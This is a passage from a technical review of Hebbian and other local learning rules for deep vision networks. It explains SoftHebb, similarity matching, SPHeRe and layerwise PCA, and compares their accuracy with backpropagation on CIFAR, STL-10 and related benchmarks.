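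Their explanation for the lack of any gain is nevertheless close to the linear argument above. In their account, each layer acts much like another principal-component projection and mostly passes on what the previous layer left, while the ban on negative weights restricts what a layer can compute. In a control that illustrates this, an ordinary principal-component projection with no Hebbian hidden layer scored 67.8% on VGGSound100 under the limited readout, compared with 60.7% for the one-layer Hebbian network. However, the projection retained far more information about the input, which the researchers were trying to keep low.

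Inoue and colleagues also tried Krotov and Hopfield's rule but left it out of their accuracy comparison because it did not scale reliably to deeper networks.

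## SoftHebb: soft competition that gains from depth

Miconi's modified network gained about six points of CIFAR-10 accuracy from its second layer and almost nothing from its third. SoftHebb, in which every unit of a layer learns from every input, gains more. Journé and colleagues, who presented the multilayer version at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, reached 71.1% with one layer and 80.3% with three, using no labels and no signal from the layers above. The update is a small variation on Oja's rule, and the gain from depth depends heavily on the rest of the design.

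### The learning rule

Unit $k$ first adds up its weighted input, $u_k = w_k^{T}x$. The units of the layer then compete through a softmax, which turns their weighted inputs into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$y_k = \frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{u_l/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the layer divides the shares. Three units with weighted inputs of 2, 1 and 0 would get these:

| Temperature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
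|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the top unit takes everything, so hard winner-take-all is a special case of the same formula.

The weight from input $i$ to unit $k$ then changes by

$$\Delta w_{ik} = \eta\, y_k\,(x_i - u_k\, w_{ik})$$

Oja's rule uses the unit's raw response in both places. SoftHebb uses the share $y_k$ to set how much the unit learns from this input and the raw response $u_k$ to scale the decay. For small steps, the squared length of the weight vector changes by about $2\eta\, y_k u_k (1 - |w_k|^2)$. If the unit's response is positive, the vector therefore grows when its length is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1.

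Journé and colleagues also reverse the sign of the update for every unit except the one with the largest response, so the winner moves towards the input and all the others move away from it. Krotov and Hopfield had pushed away only one unit, and the experimenter chose its rank and the strength of the push. In SoftHebb the softmax sets the strength for each unit, and the units with the next-largest responses are pushed hardest.

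The reversal also changes the sign in the length formula, so a unit that keeps losing while its response is positive drifts away from length 1. This probably explains why Journé and colleagues found a mix of weight vectors, some that ended up at length 1 and some that did not, only in layers with both soft competition and the reversal. Accuracy was highest where the two kinds coexisted.

### One update by hand

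In this example, the input is $x = (2, 1, 0)$, the temperature is 1, and the three units have weight vectors of length 1 along the axes. The weighted inputs are then 2, 1 and 0, as in the middle row of the table above.

| Unit | $w$ | $u$ | $y$ | $x - u\,w$ | Sign | $\Delta w / \eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 1, 0) | + | (0, 0.665, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0, 0) | − | (−0.489, 0, 0) |
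| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.090 | (2, 1, 0) | − | (−0.180, −0.090, 0) |

Unit 1, the winner, already matches the first component of the input and gains some weight on the second. Unit 2 loses weight on the first component, which it shares with unit 1, and unit 3's weights shift slightly away from the whole pattern.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the same input would now produce responses of 2.067, 0.902 and −0.045, which widens the winner's lead over unit 2 from 1 to 1.16. Without the sign reversal, the responses would have been 2.067, 1.098 and 0.045, and the lead would have shrunk to 0.97 because unit 2 started further from the input and had more room to approach it. So on a single input, the units become more alike under soft competition alone and less alike with the sign reversal.

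### From one layer to a stack

The hand calculation used a fixed learning rate. In the actual algorithm each unit has its own, which depends on the length $r_k$ of its weight vector:

$$\eta_k = \eta\,(r_k - 1)^q$$

Journé and colleagues found that $q = 0.5$ worked best. A unit learns quickly while its weight vector is long and stops when the length reaches 1, so each unit has its own learning-rate schedule. The update at each synapse depends on the length of the unit's whole weight vector, which is slightly more than a strictly local rule allows, but the length is used only within the unit. Units whose weight vectors started shorter than 1 did not learn, only some learned when the starting length was between 1 and about 2.5, and all of them learned above that.

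A layer does not pass on the softmax shares. It passes on a version of the triangle code of Coates and colleagues, in which $\bar u$ is the average response of all the channels at an image position and $p$ is an adjustable power:

$$f_j = \max(0,\ u_j - \bar u)^p$$

Journé and colleagues set the power to 0.7, 1.4 and 1 in the three layers of their CIFAR-10 network. As in Miconi's best network, each layer uses one kind of competition for learning and another for output.

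Pooling then halves the height and width of the map, and the next layer has four times as many channels. On CIFAR-10 the layers have 96, 384 and 1,536 channels. The larger STL-10 images allow a fourth layer, with 6,144 channels. Before each layer, batch normalisation gives every channel a mean of zero and a variance of one across a small batch of images.

SoftHebb trains greedily, one layer at a time, with a single pass through the images for each layer. Around 5,000 updates are enough, which on CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images in batches of 10. Training all the layers at the same time gives very similar results.

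SoftHebb learns its features without labels, but labels did influence its design. Journé and colleagues chose each layer's temperature, filter size, pooling and power by searching for the values that gave a linear classifier the highest accuracy on a held-out fifth of the training images. Someone without labels could therefore not have arrived at exactly this network. Most researchers in this field tune their networks in a similar way.

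### The Bayesian reading

Timoleon Moraitis and colleagues, who introduced the single-layer rule in *SoftHebb*, derived it from a statistical model. In the model, one of $K$ hidden causes produces each input. Cause $k$ has a prior probability $e^{b_k}$, and its inputs cluster around a direction $w_k$. If inputs and weight vectors all have length 1, the likelihood of $x$ under cause $k$ is proportional to $e^{w_k^{T}x}$, and Bayes' theorem gives

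$$Q(C_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k^{T}x + b_k}}{\sum_l e^{w_l^{T}x + b_l}}$$

With a bias $b_k$ added to each unit's input, this is the softmax at temperature 1, so the share $y_k$ is the layer's estimate of the probability that cause $k$ produced the input. Moraitis and colleagues train the biases with a separate local rule, and each bias settles at the logarithm of its cause's frequency. The multilayer version omits the biases, which amounts to treating all causes as equally common.

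Averaging the update shows where the weights settle. The change is zero on average when

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y_k\, x\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y_k\, u_k\,]\; w_k$$

so $w_k$ points towards the average of all inputs, each weighted by the unit's share of it. Multiplying both sides by $w_k^{T}$ shows that its length must be 1. Apart from the scaling, this is a soft form of K-means, in which every point belongs to every cluster to some degree.

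That much holds for any data. To show that the weighted average is the average of a real cause, Moraitis and colleagues also assume that the number of causes is known and that the components of an input are independent of each other once the cause is fixed. Their proof further assumes that a unit responds to almost nothing but its own cause. Photographs break the independence assumption badly, since neighbouring pixels resemble each other whatever the picture shows, and nobody knows how many causes a photograph has. Handwritten digits fit these assumptions better. Moraitis and colleagues used 2,000 units for the ten digits of MNIST, reasoning that each cause is a digit written in a particular style.

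If labels depend on causes in some fixed way, a layer that fits the causes also lowers the cross-entropy with the labels, the loss that supervised networks usually minimise. Moraitis and colleagues tested this prediction by training a layer without labels and then training a classifier on top of it. They then repeated the layer's training from the same starting weights while recording the finished classifier's loss. The loss fell in fewer examples than backpropagation needed. The final accuracy on MNIST was 97.8%, compared with 98.65% for a supervised network of the same size.

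The theory does not explain why a stack would work. It covers one layer without the sign reversal, and the deep network also drops the unit-length inputs, because batch normalisation adjusts channels rather than the length of each patch. By the argument about mosaics of filters, a soft K-means layer on top of another should still tend to learn bigger edges. Journé and colleagues saw only simple edge filters in the first layer when they left out the reversal. In the preliminary single-layer tests of Moraitis and colleagues, which also had no reversal, soft and hard competition were almost level, with soft scoring 87.46% and hard 87.49% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 50.3% and 49.8% on CIFAR-10. In one convolutional layer with the reversal, soft competition led by 71.1% to 62.7%. The architectures differ, but the reversal seems to account for much of soft competition's advantage,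 and the theory leaves it out.

### Accuracy against the same network with backpropagation

Journé and colleagues trained the same architecture end to end with labels and backpropagation. They replaced the triangle code with an ordinary rectifier because backpropagation did worse with the triangle.

| Accuracy (%) | SoftHebb | Supervised backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.35 | 99.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 84.0 |
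| STL-10 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet) | 81.0 | 85.3 |

Two other groups repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison and got quite different results. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón rebuilt the network for their study of hard competition, and Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline for their own method in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*.

| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | SoftHebb | Backpropagation | Difference |
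|---|---|---|---|
| Journé and colleagues | 80.3 | 84.0 | −3.7 |
| Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón | 79.2 | 77.7 | +1.5 |
| Hua and colleagues | 80.4 | 87.0 | −6.6 |

SoftHebb's score varies by only about a point across three groups, while the backpropagation score varies by more than nine. The backpropagation baseline should be as well trained as possible, so 6.6 points is the best estimate of the gap in this architecture. On CIFAR-100, Hua and colleagues found a gap of 7.6 points (55.9% against 63.6%). The architecture suits SoftHebb rather than backpropagation, which does far better in deeper networks.

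In Journé and colleagues' comparison, SoftHebb beats the supervised network only on STL-10, because it could learn from more images there. Its convolutional layers learned from 100,000 unlabelled images, while the supervised network could use only the 5,000 labelled ones, too few to train good features from scratch. The result shows that 100,000 unlabelled images can be more useful than 5,000 labelled ones, but not that the local rule learns better than backpropagation from the same images.

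Backpropagation without labels would be a closer comparison for SoftHebb. Journé and colleagues ran one such method, SimCLR, in ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and it reached 86.3% on STL-10, ten points above SoftHebb. They also list 74.1% for a 2015 method that stacks K-means in a convolutional network, only two points below SoftHebb.

The features learned without labels were a good starting point for supervised training. After SoftHebb had trained the layers, Journé and colleagues adjusted the whole network with backpropagation on the 5,000 labelled images. Accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.5%, four points above the network trained only on labelled images. They interpret this as a sign that SoftHebb's implicit objective is compatible with the supervised one. Greedy pretraining offered the same benefit in 2006, when labelled data was scarce everywhere.

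Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón apparently trained their Hebbian layers on STL-10 without its unlabelled images, since they describe the dataset as 13,000 images, the number that have labels. Their SoftHebb still beat backpropagation in the final round, 69.0% to 57.6%, so its lead apparently didn't come from extra data. But the result is only weak evidence for the learning rule, because their supervised network scored 17 points lower than Journé and colleagues' version, which was trained with cropped and mirrored images and many more passes through the data.

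### Signs of a hierarchy

The depth curves are the most direct evidence that SoftHebb gains from depth. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises with each of the three layers. On all four datasets for which Journé and colleagues plotted curves, the trained network ends with higher accuracy than the same network with random weights. The random network also improves with depth, but inconsistently and only up to a point. The number of features cannot explain the rise on CIFAR-10, because the probe receives 24,576 values from every layer. SoftHebb therefore passes both tests for a useful hierarchy, and no hard-competition stack had passed both by more than a few points.

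Journé and colleagues picked five random units from the first layer and five from the fourth, then searched STL-10 for the image patches that activated each one most. The first-layer units responded most to small, simple patches from all kinds of objects. The fourth-layer units responded most to larger, more complex patches, often from one type of object. Pooling explains the larger size, which would appear in any network of this shape. The selectivity for one type of object is more interesting, though five units are a small sample of a layer with 6,144 channels.

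They also mapped the test images with UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. The classes looked better separated after four layers than after one. Such maps can mislead, however, because a linear classifier may still separate classes that overlap on the map. When Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón made these maps for CIFAR-10, the Hebbian networks produced distinct clusters, while a backpropagation network of similar accuracy produced a continuous cloud of overlapping classes.

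Images optimised by computer to excite a single unit are just as hard to interpret. In Journé and colleagues' network, these images became more complex with depth and included textures and mixtures of edges, not just longer edges. The images from Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón's copy were less orderly, with patches of solid colour and chequerboards in the first layer, fragments in the second, and scattered, noise-like points in the third. Neither group found recognisable object parts. The upper layers make classification easier, but nobody has described how they do so in terms of visible features.

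### Temperature, output code and width

In experiments with a single convolutional layer, accuracy peaked at a temperature of around 1. In the full network, the best temperature rises with depth: 1 in the first layer, about 1.5 in the second and 4 in the third. At high temperatures, the softmax gives the winner a share below one half, as in the bottom row of the first table, so most of the learning in the layer consists of losers moving away from the input.

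The output code matters more than one might expect.

| Function between layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Triangle with adjustable power | 80.3 |
| Rectifier with adjustable power | 79.1 |
| Ordinary rectifier (power of 1) | 70.7 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 56.1 |
| Softmax | 54.1 |

Subtracting the average response adds only about a percentage point. The power matters more. A rectifier with a power of 0.7, which compresses strong responses, beats the ordinary rectifier by more than eight points. With the ordinary rectifier, three layers did no better than the 71.1% that Journé and colleagues got from one. They had tuned the other settings for the triangle code and did not retune them for the alternatives, so the comparison exaggerates the differences. Even so, they would have missed most of the benefit of depth if they had used the ordinary rectifier, which is the standard choice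 in deep learning.

Accuracy also kept rising with depth only if the layers widened enough. Journé and colleagues found this by comparing networks whose layers keep the same number of channels, double it or quadruple it, retuning each network. Part of the effect comes from how accuracy is measured. If every layer has 96 channels, pooling shrinks the third layer's output to 1,536 numbers, a sixteenth of what the probe receives when the channels quadruple at each layer. The narrow third layer's features would have to be much better than the first layer's to match its accuracy.

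Quadrupling the channels also makes the number of weights grow quickly. The number between two layers depends on the width of both, so it increases sixteenfold with each new layer. The three convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 network have about 5.6 million weights in total. The fourth layer of the STL-10 network alone has 85 million, and a fifth with the same quadrupling would have about 1.4 billion. For ImageNet, Journé and colleagues halved the starting width, and SoftHebb reached 27.3% accuracy with five layers.

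### How well the result travels

Hua and colleagues confirm that SoftHebb is sensitive to the network's architecture. When they varied the widening and the function between layers, SoftHebb improved with depth only in certain combinations. They report that changing the architecture can cut accuracy drastically, sometimes below that of a single layer. They also report results for an earlier soft-competition method in a network that widens slowly, from 96 to 256 channels over four convolutional layers. It reached 55.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.7% for backpropagation. Backpropagation was about two points less accurate in this network than in the quadrupling one, while soft Hebbian learning was about 25 points less accurate, although the two Hebbian methods differ in their details.

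Their own method keeps the size of each SoftHebb-like update but takes the sign from the gradient of a supervised loss. It reached 86.4% in the quadrupling network, half a point below backpropagation. The method isn't unsupervised or local, since it needs labels and a full backward pass, but its result suggests that the local rule's errors are mostly in the direction of its changes rather than their size.

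In *Rethinking Hebbian Principle*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss. They ran the published SoftHebb code in a network with 384, 768 and 1,536 channels and got 78.86% on CIFAR-10, a drop of only 1.4 points. This network doubles its width instead of quadrupling it, so the fourfold step is not essential. But it starts wide and ends with as many channels as the original, which may be what matters.

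Deng and colleagues also tested what the features retain by freezing the trained layers and using backpropagation to train a decoder to rebuild the original CIFAR-10 images from the features. The images rebuilt from SoftHebb's features tended to lose their colour. This would hurt performance on any task where colour matters, and the problem can't be detected from a CIFAR-10 score. Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón found many colour detectors in SoftHebb's first layer, so the loss may happen in a later layer, though neither group traced it.

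In another test, Deng and colleagues split the classes of CIFAR-100 into tasks that a network has to learn one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. SoftHebb scored 51.1%, compared with about 72% for a backpropagation method designed to limit forgetting. Local updates alone evidently do not prevent forgetting.

### Hard competition with inhibition and a sliding threshold

Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón added two mechanisms from neuroscience to their hard-competition version of the SoftHebb network, which had reached 74.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

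One of them is lateral inhibition between neighbouring positions. Before the units compete, the network passes each channel's map through a fixed filter, the difference between a narrow bell curve and a slightly wider one. A strong response then boosts nearby positions and suppresses a ring further out. Adding this to hard competition raised accuracy to 75.7%.

The other is the rule that Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed in 1982 to explain how cells in the visual cortex become selective:

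$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y\,(y - \theta)$$

The threshold $\theta$ follows a running average of $y^2$. An input that excites the unit above the threshold strengthens the active synapses, and one that excites it less than that weakens them. If the unit becomes very active, the threshold rises and the synapses become harder to strengthen, which prevents runaway growth. With this rule alone, accuracy was 75.3%.

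In the version that Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón used, the running average appears to include the zero outputs from every position where the unit lost. With 96 or more channels sharing the wins, the threshold would usually be far below a winning response, so the rule would seldom weaken connections. That would fit the small gain.

The two mechanisms together, with settings tuned for each layer, reached 76.0%. SoftHebb stayed ahead on CIFAR-10, with a final average of 79.5% over five runs against 75.6% for hard competition. Adding lateral inhibition and the sliding threshold to SoftHebb lowered its accuracy to 73%. On STL-10, hard competition did better than soft, with 70.8% against 69.0%, after only 20 rounds of classifier training.

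These results weaken the case that depth works because of soft competition. In Journé and colleagues' experiments, soft competition beat hard competition by 21 points on STL-10. With whitening and angle-based responses, the advantage disappeared on STL-10 and only about four points remained on CIFAR-10. Much of the original difference must have come from input scaling that suited only the soft rule.

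Jiménez Nimmo and Mondragón also tried to make the network smaller. They split each convolution into a step that filters every channel separately and a step that mixes the channels, which cut the number of weights from 5.9 million to 0.9 million but lowered accuracy to 71.9%. Accuracy fell further, to 67.3%, in a more biologically realistic version. It combined the split convolutions with inhibition and the sliding threshold, and allowed only positive weights because a real neuron usually either excites or inhibits all its targets.

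A different design has since matched SoftHebb on CIFAR-10 with far fewer weights. Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, reached 80.1% with about 1.2 million learned weights and only 512 final features. Their four-layer network starts from fixed, hand-designed edge and colour filters. It adds a memory module and a second pass in which the memory's output feeds back to the lower layers, and it trains for 300 rounds, compared with SoftHebb's one. The fixed structure scores 61.4% before any learning, so local learning adds almost 19 points. Anti-Hebbian updates, which make units less correlated, helped most, and accuracy fell by 5.5 points without them.

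On CIFAR-100, however, Fatan Serj and colleagues report 47.6% accuracy, about eight points below SoftHebb. An ordinary convolutional network with as many weights as theirs, trained with backpropagation, scored 5.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Hua and colleagues measured similar gaps between backpropagation and SoftHebb in SoftHebb's own architecture.

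## Layers trained to preserve the structure of their input

For most Hebbian rules, researchers devised the update first and worked out afterwards what it learns. From 2015 onwards, Cengiz Pehlevan, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues instead started with an objective for a whole layer, that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. From this they derived an update that each synapse can carry out by itself. This approach, called similarity matching, extends naturally to several layers.

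### From similarities to synapses

Take $n$ images with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and outputs $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and measure the similarity of two images by the dot product of their vectors. Similarity matching looks for the outputs that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}\big(x_t^{T}x_{t'} - r_t^{T}r_{t'}\big)^2$$

This looks hopelessly non-local, since every term compares two images that the network sees at different times. Obeid, Ramambason and Pehlevan (2019), in *Structured and Deep Similarity Matching via Structured and Deep Hebbian Networks*, review the step that gets around the problem. Expanding the square gives one term that depends only on the inputs, which learning cannot change, and two others:

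$$-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{t,t'}(x_t^{T}x_{t'})(r_t^{T}r_{t'}) \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{t,t'}(r_t^{T}r_{t'})^2$$

The left-hand term favours outputs whose similarities line up with those of the inputs. The right-hand term penalises outputs that are all alike. Now define two matrices of averages:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t x_t^{T}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t r_t^{T}$$

The squared entries of $W$ add up to exactly the double sum on the left, and those of $L$ to twice the one on the right. All the comparisons between pairs of images therefore fit into two running averages, which a network can store in its connections. An entry of $W$ is the average product of one output and one input, and an entry of $L$ is the average product of two outputs in the same layer. The updates that track these averages are

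$$\Delta W_{ij} = \eta\,(r_i x_j - W_{ij}), \qquad \Delta L_{ij} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(r_i r_j - L_{ij})$$

The network uses $W$ to excite its units and $L$ to make them inhibit one another. The rule for $W$ is Hebbian with a decay. Two units that are often active together get a larger $L_{ij}$ and inhibit each other more, so the lateral connections are anti-Hebbian. Both updates are strictly local, but the units have to settle before each update, passing inhibition back and forth until their activities stop changing. Linear units settle where $Lr = Wx$.

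Peter Földiák proposed a network of this kind in 1990, and similarity matching later gave it an objective function. A layer of linear units finds the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), so a useful stack needs nonlinear units, such as ones whose output cannot go below zero.

### Why the deep version has feedback

Obeid and colleagues built the deep version by adding up one similarity-matching cost per layer, each comparing a layer's outputs with the outputs of the layer below. In such a sum, the output of layer $p$ appears twice. It should match layer $p-1$, and layer $p+1$ should match it. The best value of $r^{(p)}$ therefore depends on what the layer above is doing, and this dependence shows up as a feedback connection. If $u^{(p)}$ is the summed input to the units of layer $p$, it settles according to

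$$\tau\frac{du^{(p)}}{ds} = -u^{(p)} + W^{(p)}r^{(p-1)} - (L^{(p)} - I)\,r^{(p)} + \gamma\, W^{(p+1)T} r^{(p+1)}$$

The last term is the feedback, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. When $\gamma = 0$, there is no feedback, and each layer learns only from the output of the layer below.

This feedback carries ordinary activity rather than an error, and each weight's update still depends only on the activities of the two units it connects. But the transposed matrix $W^{(p+1)T}$ brings back the weight transport problem. Obeid and colleagues reply that the upward and downward connections between two units follow the same update rule and use the same pair of activities, so they converge to the same strength even if they start at different values.

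Obeid and colleagues demonstrated the effect of feedback in a toy experiment. Two separate groups of ten units each received inputs that fell into two clusters, and a second layer of ten units sat above both groups. After training, one group received inputs that were about equally similar to both clusters, while the other kept receiving clear ones. The first group assigned its ambiguous inputs to whichever cluster the other group's inputs came from. It could do this because feedback from the second layer supplied context, which cannot happen in a purely feedforward stack.

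The paper's image experiments do not test whether depth helps classification. A three-layer network trained on photographs of faces learned small local features in its first layer and larger ones above. Units in the upper layers take input from larger areas, so their features would probably have been larger anyway. The paper gives no accuracy for this network. The classification test on MNIST used a single layer, whose error fell from 3.87% with 4 units at each position to 1.40% with 100.

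In a later paper from Chklovskii's group, *A Network of Biologically Inspired Rectified Spectral Units (ReSUs) Learns Hierarchical Features*, Qin, Pughe-Sanford and colleagues (2025) write that multiple attempts to stack single-layer Hebbian and anti-Hebbian networks failed to produce richer hierarchical features.

### SPHeRe's loss and what minimises it

Deng and colleagues kept the objective but dropped both the lateral inhibition and the feedback. Their method is called SPHeRe, for Structural Projection Hebbian Representation. It trains each layer by gradient descent on a loss of its own. For a batch of images, let $X$ hold one input per row and $Z$ one output per row, so that $XX^{T}$ lists the similarity of every pair of images. The loss is

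$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{structure}} = \|ZZ^{T} - XX^{T}\|_F^2$$

where the subscript $F$ means that one squares every entry and adds them up. Deng and colleagues reached this by simplifying a loss that they derive from Oja's rule, but it is the similarity-matching objective again.

They prove a lemma about the linear case, $Z = XW$, with $M$ outputs and more than $M$ inputs. In this case, $ZZ^{T}$ has at most $M$ nonzero eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $XX^{T}$ are $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $X$, and the closest matrix with at most $M$ nonzero eigenvalues keeps the $M$ largest. The loss is therefore smallest when $Z$ is the projection of the inputs onto their first $M$ principal directions, and its minimum is $\sum_{i>M}\sigma_i^4$. Rotating $Z$ does not change the similarities, so the loss determines the subspace but not the individual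 features.

In the earlier example of two inputs, the principal directions had variances of 4 and 2. With one output, the loss divided by the squared number of images is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$ if the output is always zero and $2^2 = 4$ if it follows the stronger direction. Because the loss squares each variance, a direction with a tenth of the variance contributes only a hundredth as much. Fine detail that distinguishes two similar classes may therefore have little effect on the loss.

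The lemma also raises a doubt about depth, because the ideal $Z$ is a linear function of the layer's own input even if the layer is nonlinear. Deng and colleagues checked this by training a linear branch and a three-layer nonlinear branch on the same loss. Within 20 passes through the data, the two branches' outputs scored above 0.90 on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. They reasonably take this as support for using the loss in nonlinear networks. But it also means that a linear layer could satisfy the loss about as well, so any useful nonlinearity in the features has to come from the rest of the design.

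### The auxiliary network and the orthogonality term

Each convolutional layer has a small auxiliary network, $\phi$, which halves the number of channels, averages or otherwise pools each channel to a single value, and maps the result to 256 numbers, $Z$. The next layer receives the convolution's full output rather than $Z$, so the convolution can have up to 1,536 channels as long as $\phi$ can compute a good $Z$ from them.

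The other part is an orthogonality term, which Deng and colleagues add with a weight of 0.8:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \|Z^{T}Z - I\|_F^2$$

It pushes the features to be uncorrelated across the batch and equally strong. This partly conflicts with the structure loss, which is lowest when the features differ in strength as much as the principal components of the input do.

One can also read the orthogonality term as a statement about images. If the batch has $B$ images and $Z$ has $M$ columns, multiplying out both sides confirms that

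$$\|Z^{T}Z - I_M\|_F^2 = \|ZZ^{T} - I_B\|_F^2 + M - B$$

Since $M - B$ is a constant, making the features orthogonal is the same as making all the images in the batch dissimilar to each other. SPHeRe's total loss therefore has two targets for the same similarity matrix, the similarities in the input and no similarities at all. SimCLR also pushes different images apart.

None of this is strictly local. Gradients pass from $Z$ back through the layers of $\phi$ and into the convolution, which is backpropagation over a short distance. No gradient passes from one convolutional layer to another, so SPHeRe belongs on the layer-local rung. Removing $\phi$ would not make it strictly local either. For a linear layer with output $Y$, the update is proportional to

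$$X^{T}\,(XX^{T} - YY^{T})\,Y$$

The outer factors are the Hebbian product of input and output, but the bracketed term compares every pair of images in the batch. SPHeRe therefore has to hold 128 images in memory at once, whereas Pehlevan and Chklovskii's network stores the equivalent information in its lateral weights.

### SPHeRe's results

Deng and colleagues tested SPHeRe in the same three-layer network in which they had run SoftHebb, and also trained it with supervised backpropagation.

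| Accuracy (%) | SoftHebb | SPHeRe | Supervised backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.86 | 81.11 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.18 | 56.79 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | 34.12 | 40.33 | 45.3 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the lead over SoftHebb shrinks to about 0.8 points when compared with SoftHebb's accuracies in its own architecture. The six-point lead on Tiny ImageNet is more impressive, but some of it may reflect tuning, because SoftHebb kept its usual settings, which were not chosen for that network or dataset.

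Backpropagation is 7.6 points ahead of SPHeRe on CIFAR-10 and 5 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet, but its lead is much smaller when the features are used on a different dataset. Deng and colleagues trained the convolutional layers on one dataset and only the classifier on the other. With features from Tiny ImageNet, SPHeRe reached 80.0% on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation 81.7%. With features from CIFAR-10, they reached 37.7% and 39.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Most of backpropagation's advantage in this network therefore seems to come from fitting the features to the particular classes, which no method without labels could do.

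SPHeRe also beat SimCLR in this network, by 81.1% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10, with each method at its own best settings. SimCLR's lower score is due more to the network than to the method, since Fatan Serj and colleagues list 91.2% for SimCLR in a ResNet-50, a much deeper network of the kind it normally uses.

### What the structure loss contributes

Deng and colleagues removed different parts of SPHeRe and trained each version on CIFAR-10 to find out which parts matter. "Oja loss" is the loss they started from, before simplifying it.

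| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Without $\phi$ | With $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Structure loss | 65.4 | 78.9 |
| Oja loss | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Oja loss and orthogonality | – | 76.3 |
| Orthogonality only | – | 80.7 |
| Structure loss and orthogonality | – | 81.18 |

The structure loss, which gives the method its name, adds about half a point of accuracy. Without it, orthogonality with the auxiliary network reaches 80.7%, even though that version never compares the output's similarities with the input's. Adding the Oja loss to orthogonality lowers accuracy by more than four points. So on CIFAR-10, SPHeRe works mostly by making images dissimilar, and preserving the structure of the input contributes little. How well orthogonality works by itself is unknown, because the run without $\phi$ ran out of memory. There is no such breakdown for Tiny ImageNet, where preserving structure might matter more.

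The design of $\phi$ affects accuracy more than the structure loss does. Removing the convolution from $\phi$ lowers accuracy to 78.65%, and adding a second one lowers it to 79.93%.

The table omits untrained weights, so it does not show how far even the 65.4% is above the random-weight baseline. The only such control is for a version of the network with spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. In that version, random weights scored 60.8%. Training with SPHeRe raised the score to 75.3%, while training with SoftHebb lowered it to 55.8%.

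Deng and colleagues report that the gains diminish slightly as they add convolutional layers. They suggest that noise builds up from layer to layer and that a purely local objective lacks the context needed to remove it. They do not publish a depth curve, and the final score is a poor substitute because a skip connection apparently carries a shrunken copy of the second layer's output past the third.

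In the paper's one experiment with a deep network, SPHeRe trained only the first layer of a ResNet-18 and backpropagation trained the rest, so the experiment doesn't test whether layers trained with SPHeRe can be stacked. With the first layer frozen, the network reached 78.8%, compared with 79.5% when backpropagation trained every layer. Training the whole network further raised the result to 79.9%.

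### Eleven layers of compression

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, trained a much deeper network with a simpler objective. Each of its 11 layers uses plain PCA to compress its input onto the directions in which natural images vary most. A fixed nonlinear step between layers keeps each one from merely copying the last.

Each layer works as follows:

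1. It applies nine fixed wavelet filters to every incoming channel. Eight detect edges at different orientations, and one blurs.
2. It keeps only the strength of each edge response and discards the exact position of the edge within the filter (its phase).
3. It rescales the responses, and a learned matrix mixes the channels at each position, compressing them to between 27 and 512. The rows of this matrix are the top principal components of the responses, averaged over each image.

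The signed values of two channels can be uncorrelated even when their edge strengths rise and fall together, as they might in a patch of grass. Step 2 therefore creates new correlations that the next PCA can capture.

Training needs no labels or gradients, and Passi and colleagues used only 10,000 images. They computed the principal components directly from a covariance matrix, which no synapse could do, so the method as it stands is local only to the layer. A linear similarity-matching network could in principle find the same subspace with strictly local updates.

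An experiment tested whether the top layer's features mean anything to people. Volunteers saw 24 images that strongly excited (or strongly suppressed) one channel, then chose which of two other groups of images matched them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% |
| PCA in the last layer only | 60% |
| PCA in all layers | 87% |
| Supervised, one million images | 96% |

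People recognised features from PCA on top of ten random layers (second row) less often than those from an untrained network. The recognisable features therefore depend on learning in the lower layers, which is better evidence for a learned hierarchy than pictures of large edges. People also recognised high-variance channels faster than low-variance ones, though the correlation was modest (0.37).

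Passi and colleagues then used each layer's features to predict brain activity in fMRI scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs. In the higher visual areas, features learned by PCA predicted the responses much better than untrained features did. Training the network further with labels improved the predictions, but only from layer 6 upwards. With 1,000 training images, PCA followed by training with labels did better than training with labels alone, but with 10,000 images the two did equally well.

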